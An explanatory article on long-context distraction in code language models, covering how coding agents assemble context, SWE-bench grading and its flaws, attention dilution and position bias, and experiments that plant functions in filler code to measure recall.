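# Long-context distraction in code language models

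## What a code model is given to read, and what can go wrong

A code language model is a neural network, trained on large amounts of text and source code, that writes software by predicting text one piece at a time. Programmers use these models to add features, explain unfamiliar code and repair bugs. The model usually has far more to read than the job needs, including thousands of lines of surrounding code, a company's instructions and the output of earlier commands. Long-context distraction is a loose name for the resulting errors, in which the model overlooks the few lines that matter, follows lines that don't, or repairs one spot and leaves a related one broken. It is still unsettled how much of this comes from length itself and how much of it remains in newer models.

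### Tokens, context and the agent's loop

A model reads text as tokens, units that are often a short word or part of one. The context is everything the model receives for one answer, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens that the context and the answer can take up together. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* page. Anthropic also offers million-token windows, and says a million tokens is roughly 555,000 words on its current models.

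A repository (the collection of files that makes up a software project) can be too large for a model to read at once. The projects used in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) averaged 3,010 files and 438,000 lines of code, excluding tests. Even at ten tokens a line, that is more than four million tokens, so a person or a program has to choose what the model reads.

In current products, the model chooses much of what it reads. It works as a coding agent, searching files, running commands and editing code in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in OpenAI's Codex. The program around the model assembles a first prompt from standing instructions, definitions of the tools the model may call, the current permissions, the working directory and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as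 listing a folder or running the tests. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. An agent may do this hundreds of times before it produces its final message.

Each new prompt begins with the full previous prompt, which lets the provider reuse earlier computation. When the user replies, the new prompt includes the entire conversation again. The prompt therefore grows until it passes a threshold, and Codex then replaces the conversation with a shorter version, a step called compaction.

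The user's own words are a tiny part of what the model reads. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session in which the user asks Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to fix a login bug. Its counts are illustrative.

| What enters the context | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions, saved notes, tool and environment descriptions (all before the user types) | 7,850 |
| The user's request | 45 |
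| Four files that the agent opens | 6,900 |
| Project rules that load along with those files | 670 |
| Search results for one name | 600 |
| The model's own explanation, edits and summary | 2,200 |
| Messages from an automatic formatter | 220 |
| Test output | 1,200 |

That comes to about 19,700 tokens for one small fix, and follow-up requests add to the same pile.

Engineers use "system context" for two different things in this table. It can mean the code of the surrounding system, here the files the agent opens, or the standing instructions, which many developers call the system prompt. A model can neglect either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, in its author's own records of 199 agent runs, none of the 1,705 blocks of visible reasoning mentioned guidance that the system prompt had given twenty turns earlier. This is weak evidence, because a model can follow a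 rule without mentioning it, and the author rests the claim on other research.

### How SWE-bench grades a fix

Much of the evidence on code repair comes from SWE-bench and the benchmarks derived from it. For SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues collected 2,294 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each issue comes with a gold patch, the set of line changes that the project's developers accepted as the solution. The model receives the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and has to produce its own patch.

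The grader applies the model's patch and runs two sets of tests. The first set, which has at least one test for every task, fails on the old code and passes on the developers' fix. The second set, a median of 51 tests per task, already passed before the fix and checks that the patch hasn't broken anything. The model never sees these tests, and an issue counts as resolved only if all of them pass. The resolution rate is the share of issues resolved. The developers' fixes are small, averaging 33 lines in 1.7 files, so the task is largely to find a few dozen lines among several hundred thousand.

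The grading has known faults, some of which affect research about context. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked, but it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. However carefully a model reads, its otherwise correct patch will fail unless it happens to choose that name.

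The other fault is that models remember some of the tasks. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. A model that remembers a fix doesn't need to find it in the context, so any trouble it has with reading won't show in its score.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated in July that about 30% of its tasks were also broken. The company withdrew its endorsement, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that no leaderboard deserves trust without published audit results and leakage checks. These faults probably distort model rankings more than experiments that run one model on the same tasks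 with two different contexts, though tasks the model has memorized will make the difference between the contexts harder to measure.

### An example: invoices and refunds

Suppose a shop's billing software has three files. `money.py` defines a function, `round_money()`, that turns a calculated amount into whole cents. `invoices.py` calls it to total an invoice, and `refunds.py` calls it to work out a refund. The function has a bug that makes it drop fractions of a cent instead of rounding to the nearest cent. An item at $19.99 with 7.5% tax comes to $21.48925, so the invoice should show $21.49, but it shows $21.48. Someone files an issue saying that invoices are wrong by a cent.

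The right fix is in `money.py`. But the issue mentions only invoices, and a model can fix the reported error by having `invoices.py` do its own rounding. That leaves refunds wrong, so a customer who pays $21.49 and returns the item gets $21.48 back.

A SWE-bench-style grader would detect the unrepaired refund bug only if the developers' fix came with a test of a refund that used to come out wrong. The tests that passed before the fix can only show whether a patch breaks something, and they still pass because this patch never touches `refunds.py`.

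### Five ways to get it wrong

A bad patch for this issue can come about in at least five ways, which people often run together.

| Failure | In the example | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Never shown | `money.py` is not in the context | The log of the context lacks the file, and adding it repairs the answer |
| Underuse | `money.py` is in the context, and the patch rests on a wrong guess about what `round_money()` does | The same model gets it right when it receives little besides the needed code |
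| Distraction | An old currency converter is there too, and the patch copies its rounding rule | Swapping the converter for neutral text of equal length repairs the answer |
| Length effect | Nothing in the context misleads, but it holds 300 other files | Accuracy falls as neutral text grows and the needed code stays the same |
| Myopic edit | The patch changes only `invoices.py` | Invoices come out right and a refund test fails |

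Willison (2025), in *How to Fix Your Context*, reports another division, by Drew Breunig, into poisoning, distraction, confusion and clash. Breunig uses "distraction" for a model that relies on a long context at the expense of its training, and puts the harm from superfluous material under "confusion".

A log of the model's input is enough to check whether it was given the relevant code, and this check should come before any theory about attention or length. Jimenez and colleagues filled the context with the files that BM25, a standard keyword search, ranked highest for each issue. With a limit of 27,000 tokens, the search retrieved none of the files in the gold patch in almost half of the tasks. For comparison, they also ran an oracle setting, which gives the model the files that the gold patch edits. Even this setting can omit relevant code, as in the invoices case, where it would supply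 `money.py` but neither of the files that call it.

The best template for measuring underuse is still an experiment on ordinary questions. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and a set of Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. They also tested the models with no passages and with only the right passage. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly with no passages and 88.3% with only the right one. If its accuracy falls below 88.3% in a longer context, the model is failing to use information that it was given and could have used. The same three tests work for code, where the problem persists. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests question answering over long code, reports that models often fail even when the context contains the correct evidence.

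When a model underuses its context, the cause could be distraction or length, and telling them apart means changing one while holding the other constant. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this by adding a single irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems, such as a remark about the shoe size of somebody's neighbour. Of the problems the models had solved with ordinary prompts, they solved no more than 18% consistently across all the irrelevant sentences. This measure is strict, since one mistake on any variant counts as failure. But the drop can't come from length, because one sentence hardly changes it, or from a lack of knowledge, because the models had solved the original problems. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the same kind of comparison in *Breaking Focus* and also conclude that the models have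 the knowledge but lose the ability to apply it.

"Irrelevant" is hard to define because text that looks irrelevant to a task can still help a model. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that unrelated or random text slightly lowered the score of the correct answer in most of the models tested, while related text could raise it. When asked to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", one model favoured "love" and "football", but it favoured "Spanish" when also given a sentence about Russians speaking Russian. Similarly, `refunds.py` has nothing to do with the complaint about invoices, but it contains the evidence that the fix belongs in `money.py`.

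Many experiments on code mix these causes. When Jimenez and colleagues raised the limit on fetched code from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens, recall (the share of the needed files that the search fetched) rose from 30% to 51%, but Claude 2's resolution rate fell from 1.96% to 1.22%. Length may not be the only cause, because the search chose the extra files for their resemblance to the issue, so the number of plausible wrong places to edit grew along with the token count. The drop is also only about 17 tasks, from about 45 solved to 28.

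In another run, the oracle files were cut to the edited lines plus 15 lines on either side, and Claude 2's score rose from 4.8% to 5.9%. The cut removed irrelevant code, but it also shortened the prompt and revealed where the edit belonged.

A myopic edit is a fault in the patch, and it may be caused by any of the other four failures or by none of them. To find out, one can supply only the three billing files. If the model still changes only `invoices.py`, the cause is not missing code, context length or unrelated files.

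### History

This concern predates coding agents. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested models that accepted up to 8,000 tokens of a book and found that text more than 2,000 tokens back made almost no difference to their predictions overall. It helped them predict only a small set of words, mostly ones they could copy from it.

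The two 2023 papers made the problem widely known. Shi and colleagues, working with Codex and GPT-3.5, also found that telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information partly remedied the problem, as did taking a majority vote over several answers. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy was highest when the relevant passage came first or last and lower when it came in between. With 20 or 30 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo could do worse than with none.

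These results come from models several generations old, and the U-shaped pattern was already changing a year later. *HELMET* (2024) repeated the test at up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally favoured the most recent text and often did better with the middle of a long input than with the start. Explanations usually begin with attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one.

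The phrase "context rot" dates from June 2025. Willison (2025) credits it to Workaccount2, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who wrote that output quality falls as the context grows, "especially if it grows with lots of distractions and dead ends". The commenter added that the decline began to show at around 100,000 tokens with Google's Gemini 2.5 even when the context was good, so the phrase covered both distraction and length from the beginning. The company Chroma then used it for research on how models become unreliable with longer inputs, and hamel.dev's *P6* (2025) credits the coinage to Chroma's Kelly Hong, although the forum comment came first. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* uses the phrase more narrowly, for a decline in how accurately a model recalls information as the number of tokens rises, and states that every model shows it to some degree.

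In June 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Fable 5, "stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks". This is the company's own description of its product, and it doesn't show which of the five failures has become rarer.

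## How attention and training explain lost information

A model can have `money.py` in its context and still guess wrong about what `round_money()` does. The usual explanations start from two facts: every token in the context competes for a fixed amount of attention, and training mostly rewards a model for using nearby text. Both apply to prose as much as to code, and most of the evidence comes from small models answering questions.

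### How attention works

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Attention is the step in which a token's vector takes in information from earlier tokens. Each layer runs several attention units, called heads, in parallel.

Each head computes three vectors from every token. The query encodes what information would help at the current position, the key encodes what kind of information a token holds, and the value is the information that the head passes on. The head scores every token so far by taking the dot product of the current token's query and that token's key, then dividing by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. Softmax turns the scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the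 results. The head's output is the weighted average of the values.

If three tokens have attention scores of 2, 1 and 0, raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding a fourth token with a score of 0 lowers the first token's weight to 61%, and adding one with a score of 2 lowers it to 40%. Because the weights always add up to 100%, each added token reduces the weights of the others, and a higher-scoring token reduces them more.

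### The dilution argument

Attention dilution is the loss of weight on the needed token as the context grows. The simplest case has one relevant token and n other tokens with equal scores. If the others score z and the relevant token scores z + s, its weight is

e^(z+s) / (e^(z+s) + n × e^z) = e^s / (e^s + n)

The z cancels out, so the relevant token's attention weight depends only on its lead s and the number of tokens n. With a lead of 5, e^s is about 148, so the relevant token gets as much weight as 148 others combined. That is about 13% of the total weight among 1,000 tokens, but only about 0.15% among 100,000.

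| Other tokens (n) | Weight with a lead of 5 | Lead needed to keep 12.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.9% | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 7.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.15% | 9.6 |

At ten tokens a line, the context in the top row is about the size of the three billing files, and the context in the bottom row is the size of a 10,000-line project. For the relevant token to keep the same weight, its lead must grow by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, each time the context becomes ten times longer.

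### Similar text competes hardest

In a real context the other tokens don't all score the same. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, extended the formula to two kinds of distractor. They hid a Wikipedia passage containing the answer to a question among easy distractors (a few stock sentences about grass and sky, repeated) and hard ones (passages that a keyword search had found for the question but that lack the answer). With E easy tokens, which the relevant text leads by a, and H hard tokens, which it leads by b, the weight on the relevant text is roughly

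1 / (1 + E × e^(−a) + H × e^(−b))

They then measured the leads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the heads that retrieve information from the context. The relevant passage led the easy text by 7 to 10 and the hard text by only 2 to 3. The difference between the two leads averaged 5.83, so one hard token competed as strongly as about 340 easy ones. If a tenth of the context is hard, it accounts for about 97% of the competition. Likewise, on one set of questions with 128,000 tokens of context, the first 10% of hard distractors caused 58% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's total accuracy loss.

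The formula fits another of their experiments less well. They started with one context that was 80% hard distractors and another that was 80% random Wikipedia passages, then shortened each by removing passages of its majority type. Accuracy recovered about equally in both as they shrank from 131,000 tokens to 47,000, and the results diverged only below that, when the first context had almost no hard distractors left. If random passages scored as low as the repeated filler, removing them should hardly have helped. Random passages may compete for attention more than the filler does, or length may reduce accuracy through something other than attention weights.

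Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that length alone barely harms retrieval. Each context contained one statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code. When neutral text filled the rest of the context, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 96% to 100% of the questions correctly at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. When statements of the same form filled that space instead, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

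Nearly all of that loss came from statements that gave the river a different code. Across the five models, in contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97% to 100% without such a statement and 25% to 52% with at least one. Much of this loss is ambiguity that no reader could resolve, because nothing in the context marked one code as the right one. Statements about other nouns, which are true distractors, hardly affected accuracy at these lengths. Code is usually less ambiguous, because even if an abandoned folder holds a second `round_money()`, the import lines determine which one runs.

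The better-supported result is that neutral text barely lowered accuracy. Earlier researchers had argued that length alone does harm, using a method that hides the filler from attention but leaves a gap of the same size in the position numbers. When Liu tested this method at 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell 46 points with the filler hidden and did not fall with it visible, so the gap itself does harm. These results come from one artificial retrieval task on models of at most 3 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, padding with whitespace did hurt performance.

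### Why dilution is a pressure and not a limit

The formula describes one head with a fixed lead, but a model has hundreds of heads, and the relevant token needs a large weight in only a few of them. Later layers can also use information that earlier layers have gathered. Training can widen the lead, which only has to grow with the logarithm of the context length to keep the token's weight constant.

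In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution in a 0.6-billion-parameter model that they had trained, on 256 documents at a time, to name the document that answers a query. Given 500 documents, the right one accounted for 91% of the output of a critical layer. Given 10,000, or roughly a million tokens, it accounted for 1%, and the model named the right document for only 0.2% of queries. Some of the loss came after the attention heads had located the right document. At 5,000 documents, at least one of that layer's 16 heads still ranked it first for 33% of queries, but the model named it for only 19%.

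They then built a version that multiplies every score by c × ln n, where n is the number of documents and c is a constant. A lead of s becomes c × s × ln n, and the weight becomes 1 / (1 + n^(1 − c×s)), which no longer shrinks with n once c × s is above 1. At 10,000 documents, this version named the right document for about 17% of queries, close to the 20% of a conventional search system built from the same base model. The right document received only 1.9% of the layer's attention, up from 0.18%, so a small weight can be enough to identify it.

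Sharpening attention in a model that has already been trained can reduce its accuracy. Gao and colleagues divided the attention scores of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 0.9, which should give more weight to the highest-scoring token, but accuracy fell at every mix of distractors they tested. They attribute this to training, which had fitted the rest of the model to the original scores.

Sharper scores also carry a risk. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) analyses the case in which a single distractor outscores the evidence. This becomes more likely as the number of distractors grows, and when it happens, sharpening moves weight to the wrong token. The resulting errors should look different from those caused by dilution. A model with diluted attention would fall back on a generic rounding rule, while a model that attended mostly to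 the wrong token might copy the old currency converter exactly.

### Position bias and attention sinks

Position bias means that accuracy depends on where the needed text sits, with everything else equal. It comes partly from the architecture, because a transformer that predicts the next token uses causal masking, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier ones. Every later token can therefore attend to the opening tokens, and their information spreads through many paths. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that causal masking favours early text, while the usual ways of encoding position favour nearby text, and that the two tendencies trade off as layers accumulate. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, find that these tendencies often produce a U-shaped profile, with the middle at a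 disadvantage.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the U-shape exists before any training. Causal masking gives the start of the text its advantage. The last token keeps its advantage because each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. The influence of the middle shrinks roughly as 1/(H−1)!, where H is the number of layers. With 12 layers, that is about one in 40 million. Trained models do read the middle of their contexts, so training must overcome most of this disadvantage, and Chowdhury doesn't claim otherwise.

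Attention sinks add to the advantage of the start of the context. They are opening tokens that take a large share of many heads' attention though they carry little meaning. *FocuSFT* (2026) explains that models learn to put spare attention there because every later token can see them, and it proposes a training method that moves attention back to the content. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a sink that takes half the total attention does more harm at a million tokens than at four thousand because each useful token's share is already smaller.

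In large models, the position of the relevant information now has little effect on plain question answering. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the *Lost in the Middle* test with 20 documents. On English questions, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2, compared with more than 20 for GPT-3.5 in the original work. With 500 questions, a two-point gap could be partly chance. Accuracy varied even less with position when a model reasoned at length before answering.

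Position matters more when the surrounding text resembles the task. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school arithmetic problem in the middle or at the end of up to 64,000 tokens of filler. When the filler consisted of other problems with worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems placed at the end but 8% of those in the middle, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell only from 100% to 96%. When the filler problems had no solutions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the three other newer models all lost between 16 and 56 percentage points in the middle. The five older models often seem to have solved a filler problem instead of the intended one. When the intended problem was in the middle, 76% of their wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% when it was at the end.

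This effect may not occur with coding agents' standing instructions. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) placed rules at five positions in a file and detected no U-shape, though the study could have missed a small one.

### What next-token training rewards

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token, and training reduces its average error over all tokens. Most of these predictions need only nearby text. In code, the closing bracket, the indentation and the next argument usually follow from the last few lines, and only an occasional token depends on a definition in another file. Learning to use distant text well would improve only those few predictions and barely reduce the average error, which may explain why models make poor use of it.

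Sun and colleagues found in 2021 that distant text in a book helped models with only a few words, as this explanation predicts. Shuffling or replacing up to 6,000 of the more distant tokens made no notable difference overall. These results show that trained models made little use of distant text, but they don't establish that training was the cause.

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also titled *Lost in the Middle*, studied the cause by training small models from scratch on lists of 64 words. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to begin with the first words. Models that had to recall only the last few words did best on the most recent ones. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together recalled the beginning and end of the list better than the middle. Disrupting the attention sinks removed the advantage of the early words but did not affect recall of the recent ones.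 So what a model must remember in training can affect what it later overlooks, at least with word lists.

The hypothesis covers training on raw text, but developers can add tasks that reward models for using distant context. In recent large models, accuracy varies only slightly with the position of the relevant information, which suggests that such tasks, or scale alone, have had some effect.

### The heads behind distraction

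Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, looked for the attention heads that focus on relevant text and then changed them, which gives better evidence of cause than measuring attention alone. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 20 documents, one of which held the answer, and recorded how much attention each of its 672 heads paid to that document while the model wrote its response. Only 37 heads gave it more than 10% of their attention. The researchers call the heads that attended to it most "contextual heads".

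They then compared right and wrong answers, using only questions the model could answer when given only the relevant document. When the answer was right, the relevant document received 29% of the top head's attention and the strongest irrelevant document received 12.5%. When the answer was wrong, the relevant document received 10.6% and the strongest irrelevant one received 20.2%.

Next they raised the attention on the relevant document by replacing p, the share of attention a head gives to it, with p to the power of a small number. With a power of 0.1, a share of 10% becomes 79%. Applying this to the top 20 heads raised accuracy from 59% to 91.6%, above the 84.7% that the model scored with the relevant document alone. Pushing attention away from the document cut accuracy to 32%, near the 27.6% that the model scored without the document. Raising attention in fewer than 20 randomly chosen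 heads raised accuracy by less than 0.3%.

This is strong evidence that, in this model, a few heads control whether the answer reflects the document. It isn't a remedy, because it relied on the experimenters to identify the relevant document. To avoid needing that label, they trained vectors, the "focus directions" of the title, and added them to the queries and keys of the same heads. The gain was much smaller, from 59.4% to 67.1%, and the extra attention came mostly from the sink rather than the irrelevant documents. Doubling or tripling the strength of the vectors made accuracy worse, and at full strength it fell to 45.8%. On the HELMET benchmark, with 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of context, the vectors raised the overall averages of the five models tested by less than one point, if at all.

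### Evidence from code models

Few studies have looked inside code models, and those that have don't test long contexts. In *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models*, Haider, Farooq and colleagues (2024) studied feed-forward layers, which follow the attention layers, process each token separately and hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. They used two models of 2.7 billion parameters, CodeGen-Mono and PolyCoder, on Python, Go and Java code. To find where in the model a prediction forms, they turned each layer's output into a guess at the next token and checked whether it matched the model's final choice. Even early layers sometimes matched when the context was very short, but as it grew, mostly the later layers did.

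The contexts ran from 1 to 188 tokens, so this finding probably reflects how easily a model can complete a keyword or stock phrase from the first few tokens of a line, rather than an effect of context length.

Another of their results is more relevant to underuse. When they disabled the parts of the feed-forward layers that responded to the Python library NumPy, CodeGen's accuracy on the token after `np.` fell from 61% to 41%, but its accuracy on other code fell by only about three points. These layers store what the model learned about common libraries, and the model can use that knowledge instead of the context. A model trained on thousands of rounding functions can write a plausible call to `round_money()` without using `money.py`. If the call is wrong, the error is as likely to come from memory as from diluted attention.

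*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a trained model to pick out important heads in code models from their attention patterns, and finds that performance collapses when too many of them are removed. A natural next step would be to study the selected heads in a comparison like that of Zhu and colleagues, which places a needed function among 19 irrelevant ones.

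### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in which change to the context should do damage, so experiments can tell them apart.

| Explanation | Accuracy should fall when | Accuracy should hold when |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Neutral text is added | The model has learned scores that sharpen with length |
| Competition | A little similar code is added | The added text is long but unrelated |
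| Position bias | The needed code moves from either end to the middle | The needed code stays at the start or the end |
| Nearby-token training | The needed code moves further from the point of use | The needed code comes just before the edit, or the model only has to copy a name |

The last two rows make different predictions about the start of the context. If `money.py` is the first of 300 files, the model should use it well according to position bias, but not according to nearby-token training. In HELMET, models often did better with the middle than with the start, which favours nearby-token training. Li and colleagues still see a U-shape in most models, which favours position bias.

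Theory can't predict how large any of these effects will be. The dilution formula needs the lead as an input, and the lead varies with the model, the head and the prompt. Outside researchers can measure it only in models with public weights, which excludes the products most programmers use. Attention weight is also an imperfect measure of which information a model uses. Liu found that it accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in the model's errors, far more than length did.

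These theories mostly don't explain myopic edits. A model may give `refunds.py` ample attention, and even describe correctly what the file does, without working out that a fix confined to `invoices.py` leaves refunds wrong. Working that out requires reasoning from one file to the other, which a formula for the attention weight on a token doesn't describe.

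## Tests with facts planted in code

In a real repository, researchers can't vary the context length, the position of the relevant code and the amount of similar-looking code one at a time, so they build the context themselves. They plant a fact or function in filler, then ask a question that depends on it and has a known answer. The same test on ordinary text is called "needle in a haystack."

To test a model on the billing code, a researcher could plant `round_money()` among hundreds of unrelated functions and ask what `round_money(21.48925)` returns. Each later version of the test would change one thing, by adding more unrelated functions, moving `round_money()`, or including the old currency converter as a distractor. Asking for an invoice total instead would add a reasoning step, because the model would have to trace the code from `invoices.py` to the function it calls.

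A model might answer a question from memory, so tests should use random names and values. They also need a short version of the task to show that the model can do it. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) includes such a baseline for its test on planted text. At about 2,000 tokens, every frontier model tested gave the right answer with the right evidence at least 98% of the time, so errors in longer contexts can't come from an ambiguous question.

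### Following a chain of function calls

Assogba and Ren (2024), in *Evaluating Long Range Dependency Handling in Code Generation LLMs*, ran this kind of test on code with six open models of up to 15.5 billion parameters and with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The model had to complete a line stating what a certain function returns. In the one-step task that function returns a random string directly. In the two-step task it calls another function that returns the string, and in the three-step task there is one more call in between. Here is a two-step task of the same form, without the filler:

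```python
def qmtzva_204718():
    return "hkwrplyzod"

def wexubn_663052():
    return "tbnvqasjec"

def likcor_918340():
    return qmtzva_204718()

def dyhgfp_471296():
    return wexubn_663052()

assert dyhgfp_471296() ==
```

The right completion is `"tbnvqasjec"`. The functions `qmtzva_204718` and `likcor_918340` are distractors, built from the same template but irrelevant to the question. Each prompt contained zero, one or five distractors and enough ordinary short Python functions to reach 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. A score is the estimated chance that at least one of three attempts is right, so accuracy on a single attempt would be lower.

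At 2,000 tokens, seven of the eight models scored above 99% on the one-step task even with five distractors, and the smallest model scored 93%. Distractors lowered scores much more when the model had to follow a call.

| Two-step task | 2,000 tokens, no distractors | 2,000 tokens, 5 distractors | 8,000 tokens, no distractors | 8,000 tokens, 5 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-7B | 99.2% | 65.5% | 62.6% | 27.5% |
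| Mistral-7B | 87.4% | 40.6% | 22.7% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B | 100% | 79.4% | 100% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 97.1% | 100% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 90.0% |

The last three rows show that added length lowers scores much more when distractors are present. Going from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens lowered these models' scores by at most one point without distractors, but by 9 to 15 points with five. The difference was larger for GPT-4o-mini on the three-step task, where its score fell from 100% to 98.5% without distractors and from 77.7% to 52.5% with them. A test that varied only length, without distractors, would have missed almost all of this decline.

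This also fits Liu's later result that statements about other nouns hardly interfere with looking up a code. In a one-step lookup, the question contains the exact name to find, and the distractors have other names. In a two-step lookup, the model has to find an intermediate name that isn't in the question. It has to do this before writing the first character of its answer, because the prompt leaves no room to write out intermediate steps.

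StarCoder2-7B and Mistral-7B have a separate problem with 8,000-token prompts because both use sliding-window attention, in which a token attends directly only to the previous 4,096 tokens. They failed even the one-step task whenever the needed function was further back than that. When Assogba and Ren enlarged Mistral's window to 8,192 tokens, accuracy at long distances still fell, but no longer to zero. The window can't explain the drops at 2,000 tokens, where the whole prompt fits inside it.

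The order of the functions also mattered. Assogba and Ren use "forward reference" for a call to a function that appears later in the prompt. With five distractors and 2,000 tokens, StarCoderBase-7B scored 90.0% on the two-step task when the called function came first and 38.1% when it came second. GPT-4o lost 12 points at 8,000 tokens. The pattern was less regular on the three-step task, where scores were sometimes higher with one forward reference than with none. Causal masking probably explains the drops, since the tokens of a call can't attend to a function that comes later. Python allows this order, and a prompt that lists the billing files alphabetically puts `invoices.py` ahead of the `money.py` function it calls.

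Depending on the model, 11% to 33% of the wrong answers were strings that a distractor returned. When the task was to join the strings from two functions, about a third of the wrong answers contained only one of the two strings. This error resembles a half-finished fix, although the model only had to report a value.

Adding comments that describe the calls between functions raised the average score on the three-step task with five distractors from 46.9% to 76.8%. The comments only repeat information in the code, which suggests that the models had trouble linking the functions rather than finding them. But part of the gain may come from the comments making the task easier. The comment above the last function names the function in the question, so a model can match that name and read off the string below it without following the calls.

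### Copying code and knowing what it does

A model that can reproduce a function word for word may still be unable to work out what it returns. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measures these two abilities separately, calling them lexical recall and semantic recall. It tests ten models on a target function placed at one of 11 positions among 20 to 80 unrelated Python functions, in contexts of about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

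In the lexical recall test, every line began with a random key, and the model had to copy the function between two given keys. The six larger models, including GPT-4.1, copied it correctly more than 95% of the time, wherever it appeared.

For semantic recall they first used CRUXEval, a set of 800 short Python functions for which a model has to predict the output. Accuracy now depended on position. The median model lost 53% of its best accuracy when the function moved to its worst position, usually 60% to 80% of the way through the context. (This is a relative measure, so a fall from 60% to 30% counts as a loss of 50%.)

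They suspected that even this understated the problem, because a model can recognize a sorting function and guess its output without reading every line. To test this, they deleted lines from the functions and asked the models for the original output. A Python interpreter loses 76 percentage points of accuracy after one deletion and almost all of its accuracy when a fifth of the lines are deleted. With half the lines missing, the models lost only 60% of their accuracy at predicting outputs, so much of their success came from guessing what such a function usually does.

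SemTrace, the test they built to prevent such guessing, uses functions like this one:

```python
def f(x):
    out = [0, 0, 0, 0]
    out[2] = x + 17
    out[0] = x - 52
    out[3] = x - 8
    out[1] = x + 61
    return out
```

For x = 70 the answer is [18, 131, 87, 62]. Each function has four to ten such lines in random order, with random numbers between −100 and 99. The arithmetic is easy, but no line helps predict another, so a model that skips a line gets that entry wrong.

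With no other functions in the prompt, GPT-4.1 solved every SemTrace problem, DeepSeek Coder V2 solved 96%, Llama 3.3 70B solved 87%, and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B solved 85%. When the function was placed among others, the median loss from the best position to the worst was 93%. At about 16,000 tokens, Qwen 2.5 Coder fell from about 58% at its best position to about 5% at its worst, a relative loss of 91%. Since 58% is well below the 85% it scored on the function alone, the surrounding code lowered its score even at the best position. Two other models dropped to zero, from best scores of only 23% and 12%. Many wrong answers still had some entries right, which suggests that the models missed particular lines rather than failing at the whole task.

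The pattern held in JavaScript and PHP for four of the models, though some of them couldn't do the PHP version of SemTrace at any position.

GPT-4.1 was the exception, scoring nearly 100% at every position. Štorek and colleagues suggest that it has memorized two-digit sums, so it only has to look up each line. When they used four-digit numbers, its accuracy fell by up to 31 points in the middle of the context, and with six-digit numbers it lost up to 43% of its best score. These drops could also occur because longer sums take more computation, leaving less for finding the lines, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

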